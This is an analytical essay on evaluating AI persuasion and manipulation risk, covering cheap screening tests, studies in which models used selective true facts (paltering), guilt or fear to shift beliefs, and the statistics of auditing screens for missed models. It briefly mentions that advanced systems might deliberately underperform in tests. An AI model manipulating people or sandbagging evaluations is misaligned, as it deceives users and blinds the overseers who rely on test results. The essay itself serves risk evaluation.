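Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to challenge a company that relied on a low-cost test without evidence that the test predicts effects on people. To do so, it would have to decide what counts as state of the art for manipulation,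 which the Code does not specify.

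## Whether a cheap test alone can establish manipulation risk

A model's score on a low-cost persuasion test is not enough to show that the model is safe or dangerous. A critic could cite Heron's 62% success rate with a simulated listener as evidence of danger, and the company could have cited the same test as evidence of safety had the score been 40%.

### The argument from a high score

The critic's argument has five premises.

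| Premise | What the screen contributes | What else the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heron persuades in the test | Establishes it, given enough conversations | Nothing |
| It would persuade people | Some support, if past scores predicted effects on people | A conversation experiment |
| It would do so by manipulation | Nothing from a success rate, some support from a technique count | Transcripts marked under published rules |
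| It would reach enough people | Nothing | Data on who would talk to it about politics |
| Harm would follow | Nothing | Evidence on what people do next and whether it is against their interests |

The test provides sound evidence that Heron can persuade people. Heron argued for a randomly chosen side, so a model with no ability to persuade would succeed about half the time. Heron's 62% success rate in 200 conversations is more than three standard errors above that. But under the invented figures used to set the threshold, Heron has only a 58% chance of being a high-effect model. Suppose the critic gives each of the last three premises a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.58 × 0.5³, or about 7%. That could justify a further study, but it falls far short of showing that Heron is dangerous.

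Published reports sometimes infer manipulation from persuasion alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* mentions unfair and non-transparent influence in its definition of the risk, but then states that "a significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation". In the 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro shifted the simulated voter's position in 98.8% of conversations. By the report's test, the model manipulated the voter in nearly every conversation, even if all its arguments were fair.

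One problem is that evaluators have no agreed test for manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Two cases show why a persuasion score can't distinguish them.

### A model that persuades with accurate evidence

If Heron persuades people with accurate passenger figures and fair answers to their objections, the critic's argument fails, however large the effect. But accurate facts can also mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. They ran each of 160 scenarios twice, once with neutral instructions and once with the model working for an institution that wanted a particular result, such as higher enrolment.

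The models put favourable facts earlier and chose kinder wording, but they rarely left facts out. With an institution's goal and reasoning mode on, DeepSeek v4 put favourable facts before unfavourable ones about 17 percentage points more often. Wording can make a cost seem smaller without changing the number, as when a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

These scores describe the text, so they don't show that any reader would decide differently. A human salesperson would also lead with the benefits, and people will disagree about how much of this is manipulation.

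*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. In the experiment that used standard GPT-4o with permission to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A model that misled people and a model that corrected them would therefore get nearly the same score on a persuasion test.

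The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its checked claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would give them an innocent explanation.

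Neither a persuasion score nor a fact-check can establish whether a model manipulates. The evaluator has to compare what the model wrote with a fair account of the same facts. The JANUS method is a low-cost way to start, but its baseline is the model's own attempt at a neutral summary, which may also be slanted.

### A model that manipulates often but changes few minds

Suppose Heron uses guilt or fear in 30% of its messages but moves people by only half a point on average. Such a model is plausible because tripling the rate of manipulation had no clear effect on the policy results in Google DeepMind's experiments.

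Whether this version of Heron is a manipulation risk depends on the definition. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues also count the attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself (process harm).

If attempting to manipulate someone is enough to count as harm, the critic no longer needs to show that Heron changes minds, reaches many people or causes bad outcomes. Counting the manipulative techniques in Heron's messages can then establish the harm, at least for the instructions and topics tested. This is the strongest conclusion about manipulation that a low-cost test can support, and it depends on how well the judge model identifies those techniques. Akbulut and colleagues assessed their judge model on 499 messages, for which crowd-workers had supplied 5,401 annotations.

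If harm has to follow, the half-point average is only partly reassuring, because it could mean that everyone moved by half a point or that one person in 100 moved by 50 points. Responses varied widely in Costello and colleagues' experiments, where the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more tended to move further.

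A large effect on beliefs can also do less harm than its size suggests. Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 20.9 points, but the share of participants who said they would post in support of their theory rose by only 8.5 percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance. In the GPT-4o experiments, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief below its starting level.

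Evaluators also have to ask whose interests the influence serves. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates this question from whether the influence is manipulation, which depends on how hidden it is and whether it exploits a weakness. Suppose a chatbot secretly uses guilt to get people to vote. That is manipulation, but many people would welcome the higher turnout. Counting appeals to guilt can't settle whether the manipulation was wrong.

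### Deliberative polls as a standard for acceptable influence

An evaluator could compare the model's influence on people's opinions with how those opinions would change under good conditions, instead of judging each technique. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, after which the organisers survey them again.

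The researchers took results on 65 policy proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone.

Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the chatbot conversations. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have changed people's views. The six models had similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues see these results as initial evidence that the models influence people in broadly desirable ways.

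The most serious objection is that the comparison covers only where opinions ended up. Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural, because people can accept it without agreeing on which policies are right. But in the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) summary of the theory behind deliberative polls, a decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning that led to it. If a deliberative poll raised support for wind power by half a point and a chatbot did the same with invented figures, the comparison would show no difference between them. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt concede in a later article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and they recommend using other tests alongside theirs.

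One sign that the process differs is that the polls on American political issues narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the chatbot conversations didn't narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but haven't confirmed this.

Deliberative polls aren't neutral either, because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing. A chatbot that gave people better information than the organisers had could move opinion in the opposite direction from the poll and look worse as a result. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and suggest investigating large differences case by case.

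The standard is also too narrow for elections. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and about half of the remaining proposals concern chatbots. None involves a choice between candidates. The researchers also gave the models no side to argue for, whereas a campaign would. A model could match the polls perfectly as a discussion partner and still argue for any candidate when told to.

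*DeliberationBench* is therefore more useful for warning of problems in a model's ordinary behaviour than for showing that the model is safe. Its creators likewise treat a correlation of zero or less as a cause for concern, but they don't claim that a perfect correlation is ideal, and they advise companies not to train models to match the polls.

Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to screen each new model with simulated users and run an experiment with people only when the results fall outside the norm. If all new models drifted in the same direction, none would look abnormal. The researchers also wouldn't test the normal-looking models with people, so they wouldn't find out how many of those the simulation had misjudged.

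### The argument from a low score

The company's argument is shorter. The test drew out Heron's full ability, and the test predicts effects on people, so the risk is low.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, calls this an inability argument. The developer chooses stand-in tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, trains the model to do them, and argues that the model isn't dangerous if it still fails. The guide's preferred training method is supervised fine-tuning, which here means teaching the model to imitate human demonstrations.

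Training a model by imitation may be a poor way to draw out its persuasive ability. Imitation had no clear effect on the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained, although using a reward model made those models more persuasive. A company that tried only imitation could report in good faith that extra training made no difference.

A model may also refuse to use its ability. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It more often argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. A test of how well it promotes conspiracy theories would give it a very low score, but a model that can lower belief by 14 points is clearly persuasive. *Safety Cases* also warns that more advanced systems might deliberately underperform in tests.

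Even if the test drew out everything Heron can do and predicts effects on people well, a small effect per person could still add up to a large risk if many people used the model.

The evidence that the screen predicts effects on people has to come from studies that include low-scoring models.

### Verification bias and random audits

Suppose an evaluator screens 40 models, refers the 12 that score above a threshold for election studies, and finds that 4 of them are high-effect. Nobody studies the other 28, so every known high-effect model is one the screen referred, and the screen's sensitivity appears to be 100% because of verification bias. It would also appear to be 100% if the evaluator had chosen the 12 models at random and at least one had turned out to be high-effect.

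The evaluator then randomly picks 7 of the 28 models that passed the screen, studies them, and finds that 1 is high-effect. One-seventh of 28 is 4, so the screen missed about 4 high-effect models.

| | Assuming no misses | Estimated from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| High-effect models referred | 4 | 4 |
| High-effect models passed | 0 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity | 78% | 75% |

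Sensitivity halves while specificity hardly changes, because 4 misses are a large share of the high-effect models but a small share of the models that passed. The estimate is rough because it is based on a sample of 7 models, 1 of which was high-effect. The 95% interval for the number missed is 1 to 14, which puts sensitivity between 22% and 80%.

Medical researchers make the same correction. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of those 100 and find cancer in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 patients represent 400, so their 5 cancers represent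 50. Similarly, the 75 patients represent 100, so their 50 cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

When the audit finds few misses, one more or one fewer can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If doctors had found 2 cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, compared with 87% if they had found 1. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate in this situation, which is usual for a good screen.

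#### When the audit finds nothing

If none of the 7 audited models is high-effect, the estimated sensitivity returns to 100%, but 7 models are too few to rely on. Suppose a share q of the passed models are high-effect. Treating them as a large pool, the chance that 7 random picks include no high-effect model is

(1 − q)⁷

An audit that finds no misses in 7 models is still compatible with a miss rate q of up to about 35%, because the chance of that result falls to 5% only when q reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/7). For a pool of 28 models, the limit is slightly lower, at 8 misses. The screen could therefore have caught 4 high-effect models and missed 8, a sensitivity of 33%.

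| Passed models audited, none high-effect | Highest plausible rate among passed models |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

An evaluator should therefore audit a random share of the models that pass the screen in every round and combine the results. Four rounds of 7 audits with no misses would lower the limit to 10%. Combining rounds makes sense only if the screen and the models stay similar, because audits of last year's models are weak evidence about more persuasive new models.

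Auditors have to choose at random which low-scoring models to audit. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a study that followed up all 85 participants the screen marked as at risk, but only the first 92 it marked as low-risk. The researchers used the outcomes of those 92 to estimate outcomes for the other 113 low-risk participants. This works if later participants resemble earlier ones. With AI models, auditing the first to arrive would leave out the newest, which may be the most persuasive. Letting companies volunteer models for audit would be worse, since they would have a reason to choose harmless ones.

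The evaluator can still audit more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. For example, it could draw 5 of the 10 highest-scoring models that passed and 2 of the other 18. Each high-effect model found would then count as 2 models if it came from the first group and 9 if it came from the second. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of the same correction for three screening tests, and evaluators who run several automated tests can use it.

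At $300,000 per study, 7 audits would add $2.1 million to the $3.6 million that the evaluator spends on the 12 referred models. Conversation experiments on all 7 models would cost about $40,000, with 1,000 people per model, a shared control group of the same size and $5 per participant. They would test whether the screen misses models that change opinions, but not whether it misses models that change votes.

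### Acting on a screen alone

An evaluator doesn't always need to establish a risk before acting on it. Acting on a high score is easiest to justify when the safeguard is cheap. Suppose a safeguard costs $30,000 and would prevent half of the $6 million in harm that a high-effect model would otherwise do. It is worth adding whenever the chance that a model is high-effect exceeds 1%. With the figures used earlier for Heron's screen, any model scoring above about 50% exceeds that threshold. More than half of the harmless models would get the safeguard too, but at this price the waste is acceptable. An election study would cost ten times as much as the safeguard and might not be finished until after the election.

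Costello and colleagues showed that such safeguards can exist. Their instruction to tell the truth made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and had no clear effect on its ability to argue against them.

However, a screen can't show that a safeguard works. The researchers knew the truth instruction worked because they tested it on people, and they tested it on only one model. The instruction also limits falsehood more than persuasion. Most conspiracy theories are hard to defend with facts, but a campaign can often find facts that support its candidate, so the instruction might hardly reduce the model's effect on votes. Anyone who controls the model's instructions can also delete it. A stronger safeguard, such as refusing all political arguments, would be harder to get around but would prevent voters from getting the best case for each candidate. That loss to voters should count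 in the decision, even though companies don't bear it.

The case for relying on a low score is strongest when a weak model fails under strong elicitation. An example is a small model that scores about 50% after the evaluator has removed its refusals, tried several prompts and listeners, and used a reward model to choose its replies. *Safety Cases* also recommends a margin of safety, which the evaluator can check with easier versions of the task. If the model can't persuade a listener who has no opinion on an unfamiliar topic, an election study would probably be a waste of money. Results from different automated tests are also most consistent for small, weak models.

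This is a good reason to pass the model, but only for the version and methods tested. If the company publishes the model so that anyone can train it further, someone may find a better method. Weak models should therefore stay in the random audit, though the evaluator can sample them at a low rate. The rule also saves nothing on frontier models, which rarely fail persuasion tests unless they refuse.

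In both cases, the evidence can justify acting without establishing the risk. Whether it does depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. The chance that Heron manipulates voters is the same whether the safeguard costs $30,000 or $30 million, but only the cheaper safeguard is worth adding for a 1% chance of preventing the harm. A regulator that adds it shouldn't announce that Heron is manipulative, and a company shouldn't demand proof of manipulation before accepting it. Similarly, an evaluator passes a low-scoring model because the expense of a study would probably outweigh the harm it would prevent. A company that then advertises the model as free of manipulation risk is making a claim that nobody has tested.
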